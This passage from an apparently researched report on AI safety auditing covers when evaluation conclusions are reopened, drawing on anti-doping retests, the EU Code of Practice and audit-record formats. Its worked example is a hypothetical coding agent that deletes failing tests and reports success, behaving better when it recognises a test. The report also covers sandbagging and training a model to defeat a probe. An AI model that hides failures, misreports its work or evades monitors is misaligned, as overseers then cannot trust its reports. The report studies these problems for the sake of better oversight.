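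The laboratory has to begin this review if the work behind its results was faulty, even before it knows whether any result is wrong. The IAEA's examples include results calculated with an incorrect algorithm, which resembles METR's curve-fitting mistake. METR corrected its figures publicly, much as an accredited laboratory would have had to do for its customers.

These clauses don't require a laboratory to revisit old work just because somebody later invents a more sensitive procedure. If the laboratory followed its own procedure correctly, the work still conforms. A similar rule for AI would cover bugs in grading code and faulty test questions, but not a better way to elicit a capability.

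### Retesting old samples with new methods

Anti-doping bodies do reopen results because of a better method. The World Anti-Doping Agency's (WADA's) *World Anti-Doping Code 2021* (2021) lets organisations store a sample that a laboratory has reported as negative and analyse it again at any time. Only WADA or the organisation that ordered the sample's collection can order the new analysis, though either can permit another body with authority to test the athlete to do so. Whoever orders the new analysis pays for it.

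This permits retesting but does not require it, even when a better test becomes available. WADA's *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026) keeps this rule. The 2021 code also sets a time limit, requiring an anti-doping body to notify the athlete, or make a reasonable attempt to, within ten years of the alleged violation.

The limit for retesting samples from the 2012 London Olympics was eight years. According to the International Testing Agency's *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022), laboratories retested 2,727 samples and found 73 violations. The International Olympic Committee withdrew 31 medals and reallocated 46, since one disqualification can move several athletes up. Most cases involved anabolic steroids that laboratories detected with a test that was not available in 2012. The test detects long-term metabolites, the traces a drug leaves as the body breaks it down.

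About 2.7% of the retested samples therefore led to a violation. This rate can't be applied to all the negative results from London, because the agency chose samples partly by the risk of doping in each sport and country. Weightlifting accounted for 36 of the 73 violations. For the 2008 Beijing Games, the German Sport University Cologne's *IOC* page lists 1,053 samples selected for retesting out of 4,800 tests, with 65 cases by August 2017, or about 6% of the selected samples. The IOC (2017) likewise used improved methods to look for substances that the original analysis could not identify, but had to end the Beijing programme when the time limit expired.

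The London retests used new methods to look for substances that were already prohibited in 2012. AI evaluators who reopen a result should likewise keep the original threshold and change only the method. If they change both, nobody can tell whether the old conclusion was wrong or the standard has become stricter.

A positive retest doesn't change the medals immediately. The IOC decides on each reallocation separately, and only after the sanctioned athletes have exhausted their appeals. It then informs the national Olympic committee concerned. So even in a system built for retesting, the published ranking stays the same for some time after officials know about a violation.

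### Where the comparison with AI fails

A stored urine sample contains the same substances whichever method the laboratory uses, but a stored model runs again each time somebody tests it. The model may detect the new test and hold back as it did before, so a second clean result is weaker evidence for a model than for a urine sample.

A stronger test can also change what it measures. Fine-tuning can teach a model the skill that evaluators are looking for, whereas a better steroid test doesn't add steroids to the sample. Evaluators who get a positive result after fine-tuning have to rule out that the fine-tuning taught the skill, as happened with tic-tac-toe in the auditing game.

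Transcripts are a closer match for stored samples. A transcript doesn't change, and researchers can search it with a new grader, as Anthropic did with its old evaluation runs in July 2026. If they also kept the model's weights, they can run the transcript through the model again and apply a new probe to the activations. The model can't act differently during this replay, but it may have been reacting to the original test, so a clean transcript is less reassuring than a clean sample.

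Anti-doping bodies also have more power than AI evaluators. WADA can take possession of any sample held by a laboratory or anti-doping organisation, with or without notice. An outside evaluator who wants to retest a model that runs only on its developer's servers normally needs the developer's cooperation.

Finally, a late discovery can be harder to remedy for an AI model than for a sporting result. The IOC can give a medal to the right athlete eight years afterwards, although the athlete has missed the ceremony. A developer who learns after eight months that a model with published weights is dangerous can't recall the model. Ten years is a sensible limit for correcting a sporting record, but retesting a model is most useful while people are still using it.

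### The EU's duty to update a risk report

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) includes a duty closer to what is needed for AI. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers who don't sign the code may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission could begin enforcing the Act's rules for these models on 2 August 2026. Its powers include demanding access to a model and recalling it.

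The safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, which could cause large-scale harm. Before putting such a model on the market, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report. In it, the signatory has to explain why the risks are acceptable and name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

Signatories must update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. The Commission gives five examples of such grounds:

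- One of the conditions named in the report has come about.
- The model has changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power while it runs.
- Its use has changed or will change materially.
- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Developments have undermined the validity of the evaluations, have materially improved "the state of the art of model evaluation methods", or suggest for other reasons that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

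The last of these covers a better method applied to an unchanged model. It is less clear whether a better method alone requires an update. On a literal reading, the developer has to update because a materially better method is one of the listed grounds. On a narrower reading, the five items only illustrate the general condition, and a better method counts only if it casts doubt on the explanation for this particular model.

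The narrower reading is probably right. The final words about "other reasons" to think the assessment inaccurate imply that a better method matters because it is one such reason. The Commission also says signatories needn't repeat assessments that are still appropriate. However, it asks readers to interpret the code by its purpose so that it remains effective as AI develops, which favors the broader reading. Even the narrower reading doesn't require anyone to show that the model is dangerous. An undercutting defeater can be enough, since the developer needs only reasonable grounds to think its explanation has lost its support.

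Suppose the company that makes Heron has signed the code. In September, researchers publish scaffolding that lets three similar models take over simulated networks on which they had failed in March. Nobody has tried it on Heron. If the company's report said that Heron cannot take over a network, the company has reasonable grounds to doubt that conclusion and should update the report. If the report argued only that staff would stop even a skilled attacker in time, the new scaffolding may not undermine it. Whether the company must reopen the result therefore depends partly on exactly what the report concluded.

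To update the document, the company has to redo the risk assessment, though it may reuse the parts that are still appropriate. It probably can't just rerun the tests from March. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires elicitation that is at least state of the art and minimises both under-elicitation and deception by the model. If the company finds the risk is no longer acceptable, it must add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

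### Deadlines and an exemption for unchanged models

How quickly a signatory must act depends on what has happened:

| What happens after Heron's release | Must the company update its report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The company retrains Heron in a way that undermines the report | Yes | Before it releases the retrained version |
| Researchers publish a better evaluation method | Yes, if this materially undermines the report | A "reasonable amount of time" |
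| Heron causes a serious incident | Yes, if this materially undermines the report | A "reasonable amount of time", with a separate incident report due in 2 to 15 days |
| Six months pass and Heron has gained new abilities | Yes, if it is among the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Six months after the last report |
| Six months pass and nothing about Heron has changed | No | None |

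The rule in the last row leaves a gap for results that a later method overturns. A developer doesn't owe the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools haven't changed since the last report. A capability that a better method reveals was there all along, so on a literal reading it hasn't changed. The regular timetable therefore doesn't guarantee that an unchanged model will be reassessed. Reassessment then depends on whether the developer recognises that a new method has undermined its report.

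A developer is also exempt from the six-monthly update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if it considers the model at least as safe as a reference model that it has shown to be safe. If a new method shows that the reference model is dangerous, the second exemption loses its basis for every model that relied on the comparison, even if nobody has retested those models.

"Reasonable amount of time" is vaguer than the deadlines for incidents, which give a signatory two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The difference is partly justified because an incident has already done harm, while a new method may turn out to be irrelevant or wrong. For example, a developer that reopened its reports as soon as it read the first activation descriptions might have had to revise the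 reports again after researchers found false claims in such descriptions. But a developer with a commercial reason to wait can also use the vagueness to delay.

The company could make the duty more precise in its Model Report, which must name the conditions that would invalidate its reasoning. If one of those conditions occurs, the Commission treats it as a ground for an update. The company could write, for example, that its conclusion no longer holds if a published method lets a comparable model take over even one of the 40 test networks. Nobody would then have to argue about whether an improvement was "material". The reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case asked for a similar statement.

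### Who has to look, and who finds out

Unlike a financial auditor, who is allowed to stop looking once the company has issued its accounts, a signatory of the EU code has to keep assessing the model throughout its life. It also has to gather information on whether its report needs an update, for instance by supporting outside research or paying people who find faults.

The company must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable released version, and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless it considers the model at least as safe as a reference model. Its disclosure policy may not let it delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days, unless publishing sooner would materially increase the risk. Unlike the auditing and laboratory standards, these provisions let outside evaluators apply a new method before the company chooses to.

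Fewer people learn of the outcome than in auditing, where ISA 560 requires the auditor to check that everyone who received the old accounts hears about the change. The developer must give the AI Office the updated report, with a log of what changed and why, within five business days of confirming the update. The public receives a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. A business that built a product on Heron in April might not learn in October that the developer had withdrawn its main safety claim.

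The developer must keep its description of the evaluations, including their results, for at least ten years after the model's release. This matches the time limit in anti-doping, but the developer is keeping a description of the test rather than a stored sample. The Model Report can include as few as five random examples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, although the AI Office can ask for more. The main text of the code doesn't require developers to keep a withdrawn model's weights, and its security rules expressly allow developers to delete them. Ten years later, a reader could find out what the evaluators had done but might not be able to test the model again.

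The Commission also expects developers to prepare for better methods. When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This requirement is sensible, but hard to follow while nobody knows how often such assessments turn out to be wrong.

### Company frameworks and California's SB 53

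Developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. The scores are based on what the companies had promised in writing at the time of the study. Companies revise their frameworks and may do more in practice than they promise.

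Under the benchmark behind these scores, developers are expected to keep verifying that their safeguards work, which is a version of the duty to reopen. Better scaffolding or new forms of attack may make safeguards inadequate even if the model's capabilities stay the same. Many frameworks leave unclear when a company would act on such a change. Most of the twelve developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development. A company that promised to reassess a model "as appropriate" after a new method appears could do nothing without breaking that promise.

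Several developers also measure risk relative to their competitors' models, which could stop a better method from reopening a result. If new scaffolding doubled the hacking scores of every leading model, each developer could still correctly say that its model adds no more risk than its rivals' models, even though all the models would be more dangerous than anyone had thought.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A developer could be fined this way for not retesting a model with a better method only if it had promised the retest in its framework. This may discourage clear promises, because a developer that promises to retest within 30 days of any major advance in elicitation risks a fine if it takes 40, but would risk very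 little by promising only to "consider" retesting.

The study also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Without a log of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company improved a rule in light of new evidence or relaxed it because it had become inconvenient. This also matters for retests, because if a company raises its danger threshold in the same month that a better method raises its model's score, the model may stay below the threshold without anyone announcing that a conclusion has changed.

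### Corrections without a formal withdrawal

No developer or evaluator appears to have formally withdrawn a published AI safety assessment because a better method became available. The nearest cases are partial corrections. METR corrected its time horizons to fix a mistake in its own calculations. Anthropic came closer in September 2026, when it withdrew part of its explanation of the attacks on real organisations, partly because of new experiments on stored transcripts, but that explanation was not a safety assessment.

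The lack of withdrawals is poor evidence that the old assessments were sound, because developers replace their models often and assess each new one. The old assessment can then lapse without anybody saying whether it was right. In some countries, a company that finds an error in its accounts shortly before the next ones are due may correct it in the new ones instead of reissuing the old, if it discloses the correction. AI developers could similarly state in each new model's report which conclusions about the previous model they no longer hold.

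## What an audit should record about its conclusions

To say in October which conclusions from a March audit still hold, an auditor needs to know exactly what they were and what they depended on. Researchers have proposed several formats for reporting AI audits. Most help readers judge the original test, but fewer help anyone revise the conclusions when a better method appears.

### Describing the test

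Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose a checklist of context to accompany the results of any audit. It covers six features:

- **Auditors:** their expertise and background.
- **Scope:** the version of the model, its tools, the harm in question, and whether the test concerns capability or propensity.
- **Method:** how the test relates to the harm, and how to read the scores.
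- **Access and resources:** what the auditors could see of the model, and how much time, money and computing power they had.
- **Integrity:** who chose and paid the auditors, and any conflicts of interest or secrecy agreements.
- **Review and communication:** who checked the work, who receives the results, and where to send corrections.

Staufer and colleagues scored how fully 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 covered each feature, from 0 (nothing) to 2 (comprehensive). Scope averaged 1.25, but access and resources averaged 0.35 and integrity 0.15. The scores measure only reporting, so a careful audit could still score badly. But if auditors report that a model lacks a capability without saying whether they had three days or three months, readers can't tell how thoroughly they searched for it.

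The checklist also includes questions about whether monitoring will continue, how often follow-up evaluations will take place, how long the evaluation should stay relevant, and what would make it obsolete. The last question covers changes to the model or its use, discoveries about similar systems, and technological advances. None of the 20 reports stated what would make its evaluation obsolete.

Reports can also leave unclear which version of a model the auditors tested. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) recommends that companies publish two results, one for a version that refuses nothing and one for the version with safeguards. If the first version lacks a dangerous skill and the second refuses dangerous requests, the model is probably safe to release in any form. If the first version has the skill but the second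 refuses, the company may be able to offer the model through its own servers, but it shouldn't publish the weights. A model that has the skill and doesn't refuse isn't ready for any release. A model that lacks the skill but doesn't refuse may be safe for now, though the company will need better safeguards for later models.

Recording the two results separately also makes them easier to revise. Better elicitation can overturn the finding that the model lacks the skill, and a new jailbreak can overturn the finding that it refuses. Bowen and colleagues criticise Meta for reporting that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in malicious users' abilities from Llama 3.1 without specifying the version. If a new jailbreak appeared, a reader couldn't tell whether that finding still held. Their survey describes practice in early 2025, and companies may report more now.

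*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of model evaluation and safety, sets a useful example by recording each attack result with the target model, the judge that scored it, the attacker's assumed access and the number of attempts. If a study left these out, the review kept only a narrower claim without the numbers. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) applies a similar idea to stored logs. It measures how completely the test software kept the evidence needed to reconstruct each of an agent's decisions, and treats the least complete kind of evidence as the limit on what the result can support.

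### Recording how a conclusion may change

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through an interface | Skills that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
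| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff interviews | Problems in systems they did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and internal decisions, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

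Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as very uncertain and consider the two highest levels not yet feasible. In their sample conclusion for AAL-1, the auditors give the length of the test and the type of access, and claim only that they found no evidence of a certain skill. This is a "not obtained" conclusion, which later methods rarely overturn.

The levels mainly measure how much auditors rely on what the company tells them. Higher levels also include work on sandbagging and interpretability, but an audit can reach a high level and still use elicitation methods that someone improves on a month later.

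Brundage and colleagues also want conclusions to lapse. The auditor would list the conditions each certificate depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how the company deploys it. A material change would downgrade the certificate until somebody reviewed it. Alternatively, the certificate would expire after a fixed period.

All three of these sample conditions concern the company's own system. A better method published elsewhere changes none of them, so a certificate that depended only on them would remain valid after its evidence no longer supported it. A fixed period is cruder, but it partly solves this problem by requiring a new assessment whether or not anybody noticed the new method.

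*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to state which results would have led them to a higher estimate of risk. They must also describe how the model's performance might improve within three to six months of release as elicitation techniques and tools develop. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) calls for a record of who maintains an evaluation, what should trigger its reconsideration, and what procedure to follow when that happens.

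*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) introduces a form for recording a single objection to a safety case. Each card has a version number, a date and a status, such as open, mitigated or residual. It also records what the objection challenges, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, how to deal with it, and what risk remains afterwards.

One of their examples concerns a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight. The claim in the safety case is that the drone reliably detects nearby aircraft because it combines several sensors. The defeater is that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors. In two of eight test flights, the drone took evasive action late. The card is marked open, with a note that the proposed fix isn't available on every type of drone.

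A defeater card records the history of an objection, but someone still has to decide how an open objection affects the conclusion. Gohar and colleagues have tried the format only on examples they prepared themselves, so it is too early to know how well other teams would use it.

*Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives a verdict on the claim itself. Its protocol tests whether an AI research agent needed its experiments to reach a result. Fresh agents get the same starting information without the experimental findings, and the claim fails if even one of them reaches the same score. In two audits, none of 96 fresh agents did. With 99% confidence, the chance that a new attempt would succeed is therefore below 1 − 0.01^(1/96), or about 4.7%.

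The protocol's four verdicts are pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. An inconclusive verdict also includes a reason, either an incomplete audit or statistical uncertainty. Safety auditors also need "inconclusive" and "not evaluated". In the sandbagging auditing game, the blue team became less suspicious of Oak even though it had never trained the model on a hacking exercise. The team might have kept its suspicion, which was correct, if it had marked the hacking exercise "not evaluated".

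None of the four verdicts fits a conclusion that passed and later lost some of its support without being refuted. But Ning and colleagues keep the original decision beside any later amendment, and they distinguish two kinds of late check. The first tests the original claim by giving the fresh agents only what was available when the claim appeared, while the second tests what is possible now by letting them use later knowledge.

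Auditors can revise their standards as well as their results. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026), which concerns interpretation in generative AI, recommends preserving the original results and recording who changed a standard, when and why, and which earlier results remain valid. Outsiders can then ask whether somebody changed the standard only to protect a result.

### A record in eleven fields

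These proposals cover most of what an auditor would need to record about a safety conclusion. The table marks an item "inferred" if none of the proposals includes it but the evidence on overturned results suggests recording it.

| Field | Failure it guards against | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Exact conclusion and scope | Readers take "not obtained" to mean "cannot" | Brundage and colleagues |
| Model version and configuration | Somebody applies the result to a retrained model, or to one with different tools or safeguards | Staufer and colleagues; Bowen and colleagues |
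| Access and elicitation effort | A brief search looks as good as a thorough one | Staufer and colleagues; Ulurmak and Kurban |
| What the methods could not observe | Readers treat a clean result as evidence about something the test could not detect | Brundage and colleagues |
| Assumptions, including the model's cooperation | Evidence of sandbagging appears, and nobody realises that the conclusion depended on cooperation | Staufer and colleagues; *What Lies Beyond Perception* for cooperation |
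| Known defeaters | An objection is forgotten when staff leave | Gohar and colleagues |
| Findings that would trigger review | The developer decides afterwards that an awkward finding was immaterial | *STREAM (ChemBio)*; *Evaluation Cards* |
| Expiry date | People keep using a conclusion because nobody has looked again | Brundage and colleagues |
| Retained weights, transcripts and activations | Nobody can apply a new method to the old test | *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* for logs; the rest inferred |
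| Who may amend the record | The developer quietly softens the wording | *Evaluation Cards* for naming an owner; limits on the owner inferred |
| Dated history of the conclusion's standing | A new conclusion replaces the old one without a trace | Ning and colleagues; the terms for standing inferred |

Each conclusion needs its own record, even when several come from the same audit, because a later finding may overturn only one of them.

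A trigger for review is useful only if two people would agree on whether it has occurred. "Major advances in elicitation" is too vague, and people would be much more likely to agree on "a published method that doubles a comparable model's score on these tasks." The auditor should also set a deadline for the review. For new methods, the EU's code specifies only a "reasonable amount of time."

The expiry date depends on how fast methods improve and how much harm a wrong conclusion could do before anybody corrected it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* uses a horizon of three to six months, and the safety case for the imaginary RobotCorp lasted three months. Expiry means only that nobody has checked since that date whether the conclusion still holds.

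The developer shouldn't be able to change the status of a conclusion about its own model. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to draft findings, with their responses documented. The same arrangement would work for later amendments. Outsiders also need a way to submit findings. Only five of the 20 reports in Staufer and colleagues' survey gave the public one.

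### One audit at three dates

Suppose a company sells a coding agent called Wren. Customers worry that Wren might hide its mistakes, for example by deleting a failing software test and reporting that everything works. An auditor gives Wren 600 coding tasks, finds no such case, and issues this record on 3 March 2026:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Conclusion and scope | Wren hides a failing test in fewer than 0.5% of customers' Python tasks (95% confidence). |
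| Version and configuration | Wren 2.1 as sold, with access to files and a terminal. The auditor holds a fingerprint of the weights. |
| Access and effort | Four auditors, six weeks, no access to internals. 600 tasks, one attempt each. |
| Could not observe | Whether Wren recognised a test without mentioning it. |
| Assumptions | The tasks resemble customers' tasks. Wren behaves in tests as it does in use. The grader finds every hidden failure. |
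| Known defeaters | Open: in nine runs, Wren remarked that the task looked artificial. |
| Triggers | Signs of test recognition in over 10% of runs, or any hidden failure in a new test. Review within 30 days. |
| Expiry | 3 September 2026 |
| Retained | The company keeps the weights. The auditor keeps all transcripts. Nobody keeps activations. |
| Amendments | Only the auditor may change the standing. The company may attach a response, and anyone may submit a finding. |
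| Standing | 3 March 2026: supported, relative to behavioural tests only. |

The fingerprint is a short code computed from the model's weights, and it changes if anyone alters them. It lets the auditor confirm later that a retest used the same model.

In June, researchers publish a probe for test recognition. They have checked it on real requests that look like tests and on tests that look like real requests, so it probably detects more than layout. The auditor has the company run the 600 transcripts through the stored weights and applies the probe to the resulting activations. It flags 420 runs, or 70%, but only 2% of comparable customer sessions. That is well past the 10% trigger, so the auditor adds an entry:

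> 20 June 2026: weakened. The auditor found no hidden failures in 600 runs, and that count has not changed. However, a new probe suggests that Wren 2.1 recognised 420 of these runs as tests. This gives the auditor a specific reason to doubt the 0.5% ceiling, which holds only if Wren behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test. Nobody has observed Wren 2.1 hiding a failure. Customers should not rely on the ceiling until the auditor has repeated the test with more realistic tasks.

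The company might prefer "the auditor has still found no evidence that Wren hides failures". This would be true, but customers wouldn't learn from it that the evidence had weakened. A critic might write that Wren behaves well only when it is being watched, which nobody has shown. "Weakened" is more accurate than "withdrawn" because 180 runs remain unflagged and the probe could be wrong. If the auditor had discovered that the grader never opened the test files, the conclusion would have had no support, and the auditor should have withdrawn it.

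Over the summer, the auditor builds 600 new tasks from copies of customers' own projects, with their permission. The probe now flags only 30 runs. Wren hides a failing test in 18 of the 600, and the auditor adds another entry:

> On 1 September 2026, the auditor replaced the conclusion of 3 March, which was wrong. Wren 2.1 hid a failing test in 18 of 600 tasks built from customers' projects. The auditor now estimates a rate of 3% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.7%). The weights, tools and grader are the same as in March. The conclusion changed because the new tasks are more realistic, not because of an error in the March test. The new conclusion expires on 1 December 2026.

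The old fields help the auditor explain the conflict between 0 and 18 cases. The fingerprint matches, so nobody retrained the model. The grader is the same, and the auditor finds nothing it missed when rereading a sample of the March transcripts by hand. The remaining explanation is the difference between the tasks. Wren may have behaved well in March because it recognised the tests, or real projects may contain more failures that are tempting to hide. The auditor doesn't know which, and so records realism as the reason without making any claim about Wren's motives.

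The auditor gives the reason for the change because it affects how much readers should trust the auditor's other work. A faulty grader would cast doubt on every audit that used it, while a change to more realistic tasks casts doubt only on audits whose tasks were similarly artificial. The March entry stays in the history, and the auditor sends the new entry to everyone who received the original. Financial auditors similarly must check that people learn about revised accounts.

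### What the record would cost

Staufer and colleagues accept that thorough reporting takes time from auditors who are already short of it, especially in small organisations. Gohar and colleagues say the same about defeater cards. If an auditor spends a week on paperwork instead of on elicitation, the audit may get worse.

Most of the fields take little time to fill in because the auditor already knows the answers when the audit ends. An auditor with few resources can write "not recorded" in the others, which is more informative than leaving them out. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* proposes counting how much evidence the logs contain, which requires no new test runs.

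Storage is expensive only if the auditor keeps activations. If the 600 Wren runs average 50,000 tokens, their transcripts total 30 million tokens, or about 120 megabytes of text. If Wren also has 80 layers and each activation contains 8,000 two-byte numbers, storing one activation per layer for every token would take about 38 terabytes. But anyone with the weights and transcripts can recompute the activations, so an auditor needs to store them only if the developer plans to delete the weights. Even then, the auditor could keep only a few layers or a sample of runs.

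Reviewing a conclusion costs more than recording it, but *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a change needn't mean repeating the whole evaluation. Evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about parts that haven't changed, and the amount of retesting should depend on what is at stake. The June review of Wren needed no new tasks. The September retest did, but a company that sells an agent to thousands of customers can reasonably pay for 600 more runs.

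### Confidential findings and stored weights

A full record could reveal trade secrets or show attackers where a model is weakest. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the complete report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, while the public receives a summary that the auditor confirms is fair. Bowen and colleagues suggest sending detailed results to government bodies when publishing them would be unsafe.

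Secrecy can also protect a company from embarrassment. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) therefore says that redactions shouldn't hide findings merely because they are unfavourable. For the same reason, the conclusion, its current standing and the date should always be public. A customer can learn that the claim about Wren has weakened without seeing the tasks or knowing how the probe works.

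Stored weights are a more serious problem. Bowen and colleagues warn that companies increase the risk of theft when they keep versions of a model for research that have no safeguards. A thief would then have unrestricted use of the model's full abilities. The company also has to protect those weights for as long as it keeps them, perhaps for years after it stops selling the model.

The developer can keep the weights under the same protection as its current models, and the auditor can verify them by their fingerprint without holding a copy. The developer can also delete them after a fixed period once nobody uses the model, since a retest then protects few people. If a model has very dangerous abilities, it may be safer to delete the version without safeguards even earlier. The auditor should then note that nobody can repeat that part of the audit, so any later doubt about it may be impossible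 to resolve.

### Helping models and developers prepare

A detailed record might also spoil the next test. If a developer knows that a review will follow when a probe detects signs of test recognition in 10% of runs, it could train the model until the probe no longer detects them. Santos-Grueiro's experiments showed that such training can defeat a probe before removing the unwanted behaviour. Published tasks can also end up in training data by accident, and a future model may then recognise them.

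Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, unusual text that can later reveal whether a model was trained on the tests. In the Wren audit, the auditor keeps the transcripts and the company keeps the weights, so neither can rerun the test alone. They would need a secure computing environment that hides the tasks from the company and the weights from the auditor. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but so far only on small systems not in commercial use.

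The exact triggers can also stay sealed. The auditor could publish the general trigger, "evidence that the model recognises tests", and deposit the 10% threshold with a regulator on the day of issue, so that nobody could change it after seeing a result. Ning and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for formal use of their protocol, in which an independent body would approve the question and hold the final test before the research begins. They ran their own audits without such a body. Some information will still leak, because a developer can learn from the fact that a review took place. But developers also learn from audits without such records, and customers learn much less from those audits.

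### Caveats that excuse weak audits

Some caveats apply to every audit, so they don't help a reader tell a good audit from a bad one. For example, future methods may change the result, the model may not have cooperated, and the tasks may not resemble real use. An auditor could fill the record with such warnings and point to them if the conclusion later failed.

The auditor should therefore include a caveat only if they specify what observation would make it matter and how that would affect the conclusion. For example, instead of "The model may recognise tests", the auditor should write "if a reliable method finds recognition in more than 10% of runs, the auditor will review the 0.5% ceiling". The effort field also limits how much caveats can excuse, because an entry such as "one auditor, two days, no fine-tuning" shows that the audit was weak, however many caveats follow it.

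A dishonest auditor can still complete every field of the form. Gohar and colleagues call one form of this dishonesty "defeater hacking", in which a team lists many minor objections and leaves out the serious ones. No form can prevent this by itself, because someone who reads only the form can't see what was left out. Brundage and colleagues propose an independent body that would inspect auditors' work and could withdraw their accreditation. That body could, for example, have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access.

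They also want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without good reason, not just list the refusal as a limitation. Under that rule, if Wren's developer had refused without good reason to replay the 600 transcripts in June, the auditor could not have left the March conclusion marked as supported.
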